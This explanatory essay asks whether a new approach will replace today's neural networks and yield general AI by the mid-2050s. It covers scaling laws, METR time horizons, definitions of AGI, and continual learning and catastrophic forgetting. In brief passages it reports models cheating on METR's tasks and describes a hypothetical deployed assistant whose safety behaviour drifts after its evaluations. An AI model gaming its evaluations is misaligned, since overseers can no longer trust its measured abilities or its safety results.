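# Will a new approach replace today's neural networks and lead to general AI by the mid-2050s?

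## What does it mean to replace today's neural networks?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can learn and do the range of intellectual work that people can, including work it wasn't trained to do. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable number, called a weight. Developers set these weights in a long and costly training run and then mostly leave them fixed. Some researchers expect general AI to come from enlarging and extending these systems. Others think the systems have a flaw that making them larger won't fix, and that general AI will need a different approach. A common complaint is that the systems stop learning once training ends. These critics disagree among themselves about how different the new approach would have to be, and about whether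 redirected research could find it by about 2056.

### Making and using a large language model

Most of the leading systems are large language models, or LLMs, and their training begins with a guessing exercise known as pre-training. Software cuts an enormous body of text into short pieces and runs a passage through the network, which outputs a probability for every piece that might come next. The real text supplies the answer. If the network gave the true next piece a probability p, its error is −log p, which is close to zero for a confident correct guess and very large for a confident wrong one. The software then works backwards through the network's layers, calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and shifts every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

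new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error for that weight

Deep learning means training many-layered networks in this way. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold a great deal of grammar and many facts that no programmer put there, because these help to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, reports that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

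Nearly all of these models use the transformer, a design from 2017. Its distinctive part is "attention", which calculates, for each position in a text, how heavily to draw on each earlier position.

Pre-training produces a model that continues text, so developers train it further to make it a useful assistant. They show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this later training and from letting models reason for longer when in use, rather than from larger models alone.

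The model stops learning once training ends. When it answers a question, the calculation runs only forwards and leaves the weights unchanged. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a model from 2026, gives May 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. Any later information has to reach the model through its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time.

Suppose an office assistant based on such a model writes to "Dr Reed" on Monday, and the user points out that Reed is a professor. The assistant gets the title right for the rest of that conversation because the correction is in its context window. Researchers call this in-context learning. When the user opens a new conversation on Tuesday, the window is empty and the model's weights have not changed, so the assistant writes to "Dr Reed" again. Many products prevent this by saving a note ("Reed is a professor")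 and adding it to the new context window, which corrects the letter without changing the model. The essay *Continual Learning* distinguishes between storing an experience, as the note does, and learning from it. A system that had learned from the correction might also take more care over the titles of other academics.

"Fixed" is a slight simplification. Developers sometimes retrain their models, so the weights change between versions, though not through use. In at least one experiment, a model also changed its own weights. Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model of 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its own graded answers. The model diagnosed its failures and edited the weights responsible, without the usual training calculation, and its accuracy on new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Liu still describes the ordinary model as "trained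 once and frozen", which is a fair description of the models people use.

### Four sizes of change

"Replacing" this arrangement could mean adding a stage to the training or throwing the whole network away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) arranges the advances behind today's LLMs as an "evolutionary tree": neural networks in the 1950s, networks of several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the LLM in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. All current chatbots share a recent common ancestor. On this tree, the further back a proposed successor's common ancestor with the LLM lies, the more of today's approach it would replace.

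| Change | What would survive | Comparable step on Alexander's tree |
|---|---|---|
| A new training stage | The architecture and the learning rule | Human feedback (2022), long reasoning (2024) |
| A new architecture | Deep learning | The transformer (2017) |
| A new learning rule | Neural networks of some kind | Modern deep learning (2010) |
| No neural networks | Computers and data | None: the branch leaves before the 1950s |

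A neural network's architecture determines which units connect to which, and so how information flows when the network runs. Its learning rule determines how and when the weights change. A laboratory could replace the transformer with another architecture and still train the new network by backpropagation, with the weights fixed on release. It could also keep the transformer and change the learning rule so that the weights shift a little with every conversation. Abandoning neural networks altogether would mean relying on something like the explicit, hand-written rules of older AI, which struggled with many tasks that deep learning later handled. Alexander thinks this is probably unnecessary, because the human brain is a neural network and has general intelligence.

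The best-known critics would branch off at different points on the tree. Alexander reads Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, as wanting to keep deep learning but abandon LLMs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wants agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes a proposal of his that changes the learning rule but keeps the network. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom and Doom 1*, looks for a single brain-like design that can work out any job for itself. He would branch off lower still, near the point where artificial networks and the brain diverge. Alexander also uses the ages of the branches to estimate the wait for another advance of the same size. The estimated wait is short enough that, on his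 argument, needing a new paradigm is no reason to think general AI is remote.

People who agree that LLMs lack something essential can still disagree about whether fixing it would amount to replacing them. Sutton would address the missing memory with a different way of learning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a small add-on module whose weights keep adjusting to new experience might be enough, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Liu's experiment is harder to classify because the network is an ordinary one but changed its weights in a way foreign to deep learning.

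### What counts as general AI

They can also disagree about what the thing is essential for. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes general AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu, 2026) sets beside those of OpenAI's rivals. This definition tests only output, so a model with fixed weights and a good system for storing and retrieving information would pass if it could do most paid work better than people.

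Hendrycks and colleagues instead define general AI as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide human cognition into ten abilities, following a standard theory in the psychology of intelligence, and give each ability ten points. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage. The tests of this ability resemble the case of Professor Reed. An evaluator tells the system something, such as that the user has changed employers. After the equivalent of two days' or a week's further experience, the evaluator starts a new session and checks whether the system applies the information without being reminded. The system can't use external tools such as internet search. Hendrycks and colleagues call very long context windows and searches of stored documents "contortions"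 that use a strength in one ability to compensate for the lack of another.

The scores date from October 2025, and newer models would do better on many of the ten abilities. Perfect memory would have raised GPT-5's total only from 57 to 67, so on this definition memory was one gap among several. A system with no memory but perfect scores on everything else would reach 90, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a total would hide a serious disability, a kind of amnesia. Because adding scores lets strengths offset weaknesses, Fourati recombines the same scores in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) using averages that penalise imbalance. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so a system with no memory would score zero however well it did on the other abilities. GPT-5's two scores for retrieving stored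 knowledge, 67% for fluency and 0% for avoiding invented facts, have an ordinary average of 33.5% and a geometric mean of zero.

Google DeepMind's definition treats the filing system differently. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also list ten faculties, including learning and memory, and compare the AI system on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that scores above the sample's median on all ten does at least as well as half of these people on each faculty. They take no position on how a system achieves its results, and they judge it together with any built-in tools, so a note-keeping program that ships with the assistant would count as part of its memory. They concede the awkward consequence that a model becomes "more intelligent" when somebody builds better software around it, as if a person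 became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Judging the whole system instead of only the model's weights can change a test result considerably. The ARC-AGI-3 test places an AI agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions and leaves it to discover the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). People judging the whole system can fairly cite the higher score, but those who count only what the weights contain will use the lower one. The organisation behind the test cautions that even a perfect score would not prove general AI.

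OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, both said after Astra's release that general AI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition. There is no generally accepted test for general AI, and others would put the date much earlier or much later. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the first LLMs already qualified because they were general, even if not very good. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term early on, requires a system that is much more compact than a human being and has read far less, yet learns and reasons much better. General AI would not require replacing today's neural networks under Agüera y Arcas's standard, but Bach's definition almost requires it.

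*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a more radical objection, that no standard based on human abilities deserves the word "general". It cites a theorem that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem is sound, but it covers all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. It doesn't settle whether one system could do the work that people do, which is what most of this dispute is about. If general AI must be able to *learn* that work, including work outside its training, then the definition must include some form of lasting learning. Whether a notebook counts as lasting learning remains open.

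### Four questions in one

Whether a new approach will replace today's neural networks and lead to general AI by the mid-2050s depends on four things: whether current methods suffice, whether a better method exists, whether research would find it, and whether developers could scale it up by 2056. If current methods lead to general AI soon enough, it will arrive without a replacement. For a new approach to get there first, current methods must fall short or take too long, and the other three conditions must all hold. If each of those three has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is only about even. But this calculation can understate the odds, because there are many candidate methods and only one has to work.

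Current methods here include larger versions of today's models, as well as new training stages, longer reasoning, tools and notes, all of which developers have added without changing the learning rule. Anyone who argues that current methods can't lead to general AI must therefore show that some ability would stay out of reach however far developers extended them.

The easiest of the four to believe is that a better method exists in some form, since brains learn throughout life. It is less clear that such a method would run well on computers, or beat an LLM with the same funding. Finding it depends on people, money and luck, and there is little evidence to go on. *Continual Learning* argues that nobody can forecast when an ability will arrive if its measured progress is zero, because there is no trend to extend. The warning is fair, but the zero is partly a result of the scoring. Hendrycks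 and colleagues award points in whole percentages, mostly for passing a test outright, so a partial advance could easily add nothing to the score.

Scaling up is a separate hurdle because a method can work in a small experiment years before anyone builds a leading system with it. By Alexander's count, five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercial success to use it, and developers spent most of that time building larger models. A laboratory that found a new method in 2030 would start with far more computing power than the transformer's developers had, but if the discovery came in 2054, the laboratory might have only a working demonstration by the deadline, not general AI.

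## Is scaling up current methods enough?

If larger and better-trained versions of today's models become general AI, general AI won't require a new approach. People who expect this point out that a language model's error falls predictably as developers use more computing power for training, and that the tasks AI agents can finish have grown longer at a steady rate for years.

### What ten times the computing power buys

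Scaling means improving a system with more computing power, data or weights while leaving the basic method alone. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes and measured each one's average error in predicting the next piece of text, using the −log p of pre-training. When they divided the computing power well between the model's size and the length of its training, the error L followed a simple formula:

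L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the researchers' results. Because the exponent is small, progress takes a lot of computing power. Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the error falls by 11%. A small training run's error of 2.66 would fall to 2.37, and to 2.11 after another tenfold increase. The model's typical probability for the correct next piece would rise from 7% to 9% and then to 12%. Halving the error takes about a million times the computing power.

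Laboratories kept paying because the curve was so regular. Some of the trends held over more than seven powers of ten, so a developer could estimate from small runs what a very expensive one would achieve. The error can't fall to zero, though, since most sentences could continue in several ways. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who introduced a model named Chinchilla, therefore used a formula with a floor:

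L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain if both were unlimited. The other letters are fitted constants.

The 2020 paper also contains evidence that the architecture matters. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network that reads text in order and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. The LSTMs predicted the opening of a passage as well as the transformers did, but they stopped improving after fewer than a hundred tokens (words or parts of words) of context, while the transformers kept improving. By contrast, changing a transformer's depth or width hardly affected its error if the total number of weights stayed the same. Anyone who had extrapolated from LSTMs alone would have overestimated the resources needed to reach a given error. A future architecture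 might improve on the transformer in the same way, so a good scaling law doesn't prove that the current design is the best.

The formula predicts a model's error on text, and nobody has a reliable way to work out from that error which abilities the model will have. So the formula also doesn't predict when a model will be able to manage a project or do research.

### How long a task can AI agents finish?

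METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability more directly. It records how long skilled people take to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a horizon of five hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though it may work much faster than the person.

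METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The older figures below are from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025).

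| Period | Doubling time | Equivalent growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 report | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Even forecasters who took the trend seriously underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this guess looked "much too conservative", because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The November result, a working week of about 40 hours, is near the top of Cotra's range. If the doubling continued, the horizon would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months.

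The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. The range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because few tasks are long enough to test such a model. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. Cheating is a newer problem. In June METR gave up on a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the horizon as 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

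Two reanalyses suggest that the growth is real. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The remaining worry is that METR may have used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it can't explain the recent speed-up, which happened on longer tasks.

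A more serious doubt is whether the trend holds outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how models perform in actual work at OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's doubling time, a gap that size would mean a delay of only about a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated, so the delay was getting longer.

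### What AI researchers thought in early 2025

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of the AI researchers who responded said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield general AI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The accompanying study, by 24 experienced researchers, named several weaknesses of AI systems at the time, including poor long-term planning, no continual learning and no lasting memory of particular events.

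AAAI (2025) received 475 responses. About two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. They chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people, who may be those with the strongest views on general AI.

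Respondents may also have interpreted "current AI approaches" differently, some as larger models trained on more text and others as including reinforcement learning, tools and long reasoning. The question set no deadline, so the answers can't be turned into a forecast for 2056. They are also old. AAAI published them in March 2025, when the best time horizon on METR's tasks was about an hour. Long-term planning has improved a great deal since then, but there has been much less progress on continual learning.

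### AlphaStar's 60,000 years

A system can finish long tasks and still learn very slowly. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) considers this the decisive flaw, arguing that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little new data and that a large stock of slowly acquired skills is no substitute.

The main example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached the Grandmaster league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then, according to Bouchard, played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard compares this with an imagined person who plays 16 hours a day from birth and turns professional at 35, after about 23 full years of play. On these figures, AlphaStar played more than 2,500 times as much as the person, even though the human figure is absurdly high.

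The figure for AlphaStar is less certain. DeepMind reports training 12 agents in parallel for 44 days, and at the speed it gives, they would have played for about 13,300 years in total, or 1,100 years each. The ratio of AlphaStar's practice to a person's then falls to about 580 for all the agents together and about 50 for a single agent. A realistic human figure raises the ratio again, because ten years of practice at eight hours a day is only 3.3 years of continuous play. AlphaStar needed far more practice than a person by any of these estimates.

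But a person comes to StarCraft already knowing what soldiers, walls and high ground are for, while AlphaStar's network had to learn everything from games. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps by disguising the things that players normally recognise in a simple platform game, such as ladders, enemies and solid ground. With the main visual cues hidden together, people took more than 20 minutes to finish a game that had taken them less than two. Hiding the same kinds of cue hardly affected a learning program, which had never relied on them.

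Steven Byrnes has a good reply to this. Even if a person's first 18 years count as training, there is still no general learning algorithm that could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

The same dispute arises over language. A 12-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words, while recent open models train on 15 to 40 trillion pieces of text, over 100,000 times as much. Children also see, and by one rough estimate, a child's eyes send the brain about 15 times as much information in 12 years as the largest of those text collections contains. But people blind from birth receive none of this visual information and are just as intelligent, so the quantity of sensory data is unlikely to be the main reason children need so many fewer words.

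Size is another possible explanation. The brain has something like 150 trillion connections, many more than the number of weights the largest LLMs are thought to have, and larger networks need less data to reach the same error. Hoffmann's formula can be used to estimate how much this could explain. For a model of 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text, increasing the number of weights, N, without limit removes the term A/N^α. The same error could then be reached with between a quarter and an eighth of the text, depending on which published constants one uses. That reduction is useful but tiny compared with a factor of 100,000. The formula may not hold for networks like the brain.

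So part of the gap seems to be real, though it isn't a fixed property of deep learning. EfficientZero V2, a system from 2024, played each of 26 Atari games for about two hours and also practised in a simulation it had learned. It beat the human benchmark on 15 of the games. But on Private Eye, which requires long exploration and gives rare rewards, it scored about 100 points against the human benchmark of almost 70,000. LLMs can also learn quickly in a sense, because after their slow and expensive training they often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in the context window.

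Slow learning also matters less when developers can copy the result. Every new StarCraft professional has to start as a beginner, but DeepMind could run copies of AlphaStar on as many machines as it liked. If 60,000 years of practice is spread over a million copies, it comes to about 22 days each. Very inefficient training can therefore still be worthwhile for work that many people do in much the same way.

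Bouchard's argument is harder to answer when the data don't exist or the work keeps changing, because copying doesn't help in those cases. Most psychotherapy sessions aren't recorded because of privacy rules, and a factory worker may use a machine that appears in no online video. Bouchard also reports a conjecture among leading players that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because its opponents were learning between matches and it wasn't. There were only about 1,000 Grandmasters worldwide, so the same people played it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it.

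### The price of more reinforcement learning

Developers might try to make up for slow learning by supplying far more experience. Against this, Bouchard cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling the reinforcement learning of LLMs by as much again as developers had already scaled it would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Bouchard expects the gain would be modest.

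The figures imply that "as much again" means another factor of about a million. The first increase was affordable because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the total cost. If pre-training costs P and reinforcement learning costs a millionth of P, multiplying the reinforcement learning by a million raises its cost to P, which only doubles the total. Multiplying it by a million again raises the total to about a million times P, or half a million times the previous total.

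This arithmetic is sound, and it means that one source of fast progress was temporary. Greenblatt had noticed in August 2025 that large increases in reinforcement learning brought no very large jumps in ability, which fits Ord's picture. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) used a similar idea to forecast that growth in horizons, then about tenfold a year, would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. There was no sign of the slowdown by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, but it could yet come in 2027.

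Ord's calculation makes another millionfold increase look hopeless, but it assumes that developers keep using the same method at the same efficiency. They could also write better practice problems, help models learn more from each attempt, or let a finished model reason for longer, all of which count as current methods. The calculation doesn't show how much progress developers could make without a millionfold increase.

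### Problems outside the training

Bouchard's last objection to scaling is about generalisation, which means performing well in situations unlike those in training. The AI researcher François Chollet began the ARC-AGI tests in 2019 to try to measure this. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules vary between puzzles, so memorised answers help little. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. By that December, the company's o3 model had reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

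ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the ARC-AGI test, places agents in unfamiliar environments, all of which human testers could solve. Agents score higher if they need few actions compared with people. Leading models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, or 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved between requests.

Bouchard had written that scaling doesn't seem to improve generalisation, "except maybe very meagerly". A rise of that size in six months is hard to reconcile with this claim, though better generalisation may not explain all of it. A developer that knows the format can train a model on similar games, which makes the real test more familiar. The last 37 points also came from helping the model keep track of what it had already worked out, with no change to its weights.

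The models do worse on METR's open-ended tasks. When they designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at designing tests. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, and Epoch AI, a research group, found similar weaknesses when it gave models its own staff's work.

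A plausible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning needs a score. A computer can check a program or a formal proof in moments, but it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice, and even then only one choice has been scored. A system that needs thousands of times more feedback than a person will struggle most with such work. Current methods may still be enough if skills from mathematics and programming transfer to it, but METR's trend on checkable tasks provides little evidence of how well those skills transfer.

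### Which sceptical predictions have failed?

Bouchard was most clearly wrong about new ideas. In 2025, Bouchard asked why LLMs hadn't produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that a millionfold increase in scale would produce one. Within about a year, AI systems had solved several famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved in November 2026 with a computer-checked proof. Bouchard's claim that scaling was "running out of steam" has also held up badly so far, at least on METR's measure. Bouchard also predicted a crash in the value of AI companies. Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 was a blockbuster, as Newsroom America notes, but Bouchard gave no date for the crash, so it could still happen.

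Bouchard put the chance of general AI by the end of 2032 at well below 1 in 1,000, and later put the chance by the end of 2034 at less than 1 in 5,000. Nothing that happened in 2026 could refute such forecasts, but odds that long are reasonable only if the arguments behind them are almost certain, and two of those arguments have fared badly within a year. The survey's majority took a weaker position that is easier to defend, because it requires only one essential ability to stay out of reach.

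The ability most likely to do so is adapting to a changing task after a few examples and keeping what was learned, as AlphaStar's opponents did. METR's time horizons and ARC-AGI-3 barely test this ability. A model may adapt a good deal during a single task, but it starts the next one with the same weights.

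## Why do neural networks stop learning once training ends?

Developers can still adjust a neural network's weights after releasing it. They could keep training it by treating each user's corrections as new examples, but they almost never do. The practical reasons are cost, testing, safety and privacy. The technical reasons are that training on new material tends to damage a network's older skills and, if it goes on long enough, can weaken the network's ability to learn at all. Researchers disagree about which reasons matter more. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that today's LLMs are largely static because of forgetting, while *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is that it loses its certification. A new learning method would remove only the technical obstacles.

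### Practical reasons for fixing the weights

A provider can serve one set of weights to all its users. If the model learned separately from each user, the provider would have to store and run a different version for every person. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen suggests that this kind of expense often holds back methods that might otherwise work.

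Testing is a bigger obstacle. Evaluators test one set of weights, and their results apply to the released model only while those weights stay the same. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware during its tests and then learns from its users. Many users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason for their request, such as checking their own company's security. If training rewards the assistant for satisfying them, it gradually refuses less often, and six months later the test results no longer describe it, even though nobody has attacked it.

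The same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training, so new learning can weaken either. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) compares three strategies for training the model Llama-2-7B to avoid toxic language, then bias, then following harmful requests. None kept all the earlier improvements while adding new ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) adds that someone could plant false information for a fast-learning model to absorb.

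Privacy is a problem because learning is hard to undo. A provider can delete a customer's address if an assistant has saved it in a note. But once training has spread the address across billions of weights, the provider has no reliable way to remove it, and the model might reveal it to another customer.

A perfect learning method would not solve most of these problems. It could even make testing harder, because a model that learned faster would diverge faster from the version that evaluators approved.

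### How new training overwrites old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. Suppose a network has a single weight, w. Its error is (w − 2)² on task A and (w − 6)² on task B. Training on A sets w to 2. Training on B then moves w to 6, and the error on A rises from 0 to 16. The second round of training never calculates the error on A, so nothing keeps w near 2. Training on both tasks at once would set w to 4, with an error of 4 on each.

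One weight can't do better than that compromise, but real networks have billions of weights and usually many ways to perform a task. Suppose the network has a second weight, v, which starts at zero and affects only task B, whose error becomes (w + v − 6)². Setting w = 2 and v = 4 would perform both tasks perfectly. But after task A, w is 2 and v is 0. Raising either weight reduces the error on B equally fast, so ordinary training raises both by the same amount and stops at w = 4 and v = 2. The error on B is then zero, but the error on A has risen to 4, so the network has forgotten part of task A even though its two weights could have performed both tasks perfectly.

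Researchers call this tension the stability-plasticity trade-off. If a network's weights change easily, it learns new things but loses old ones, whereas if they hardly change, it keeps what it has learned but struggles to learn more. As with the second weight, spare capacity can soften the trade-off if the training method uses it.

### The classic remedies and their costs

Replay is the simplest remedy. The developer keeps some examples of the old task and mixes them into the training for the new one. In the two-weight network, the examples of task A pull w back towards 2 while v rises to 4.

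Replay requires the developer to store the old data and use computing power to train on it again. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored data would grow with each one. But a small sample is often enough. According to *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025), replaying 1–5% of the original data can limit forgetting effectively, though no method guarantees that a network keeps everything it has learned.

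A language model can also write its own replay data, since it has learned to produce text like the text it trained on. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a model generate text before new training, then penalised it during that training for changing its predictions on the text. A model with a billion weights learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with almost no loss on tests of science and general knowledge. The method fails when the network has no spare capacity. A tiny model that had trained on 17,000 pieces of text per weight could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

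Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which needs no old data during the new training. After task A, the developer records the value of every weight, θ*, and estimates each weight's importance, F, from how sharply the error on A would rise if that weight moved. Training on task B then minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

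L_B is the error on task B, the sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, and pulls harder on more important weights. In the two-weight network, F is 2 for w and 0 for v. With λ = 1, the penalty is (w − 2)², exactly the error on task A, so training finds w = 2 and v = 4. A penalty that pulled equally hard on both weights, (w − 2)² + v², would do worse, because training would stop at about w = 3.3 and v = 1.3, with an error of 1.8 on each task.

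In a real network the penalty only approximates the old error, and the approximation gets worse as the weights move away from their old values. The penalty still helped a network learn several Atari games in turn. On a scale where human-level play of all ten games would score 10, ordinary training stayed below 1, because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. EWC roughly triples how many numbers a developer must store, since each weight also needs its old value and its importance. It also slows new learning slightly, which Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed in a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*.

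Replay worked far better than EWC in a comparison on large robot-control models. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), two such models learned ten tasks in sequence. With ordinary training, success rates on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points for one model and 75 for the other. With EWC, they fell by 61 and 77 points. Replaying a fifth of the old data almost eliminated the drop.

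The last of the classic remedies gives each task its own module, either by adding units to the network or by training a separate network. Task B then gets a new weight, set to 6, while task A's weight stays at 2. If the developer freezes the old module, the network can't forget. But the system grows with every task, it needs a way to choose the right module, and what one module has learned doesn't automatically help another. Modules suit a fixed list of games better than an office assistant's work, which doesn't divide neatly into tasks.

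### When a network can no longer learn

All three remedies protect old knowledge. A network that trains for long enough can have the opposite problem, loss of plasticity, in which it gets worse at learning anything new. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Rich Sutton and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024).

The researchers turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a sequence of thousands of small tasks. In each, a network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats from houses. It trained on 600 pictures of each kind, was tested on 100 new ones of each, and moved on to another pair. The tasks didn't become harder, and the test never covered earlier pairs, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, where guessing would score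 50%. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which is a much simpler model. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

The failure was more dramatic in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant got better at walking for about 3 million time steps before its performance collapsed. By 20 million steps it failed every attempt, even though its environment had not changed.

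Dohare and colleagues looked for causes in networks that had learned to recognise handwritten digits 800 times, with the pixels scrambled differently each time. Up to 25% of the units had died, meaning that their total input was negative for every example. Units of this type then output zero, and the slope of the error for their incoming weights is also zero, so training no longer changes those weights. The surviving units had become more redundant, and the networks' weights had grown, which tends to slow learning.

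Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small step to ordinary training. After each update, the algorithm revises a usefulness score, u, for every unit:

new u = 0.99 × old u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's output, and the sum is the total size of the weights that carry it to the next layer. From time to time, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the replacement doesn't disturb the network at first. It also protects the new unit from replacement until it has had time to become useful. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 updates.

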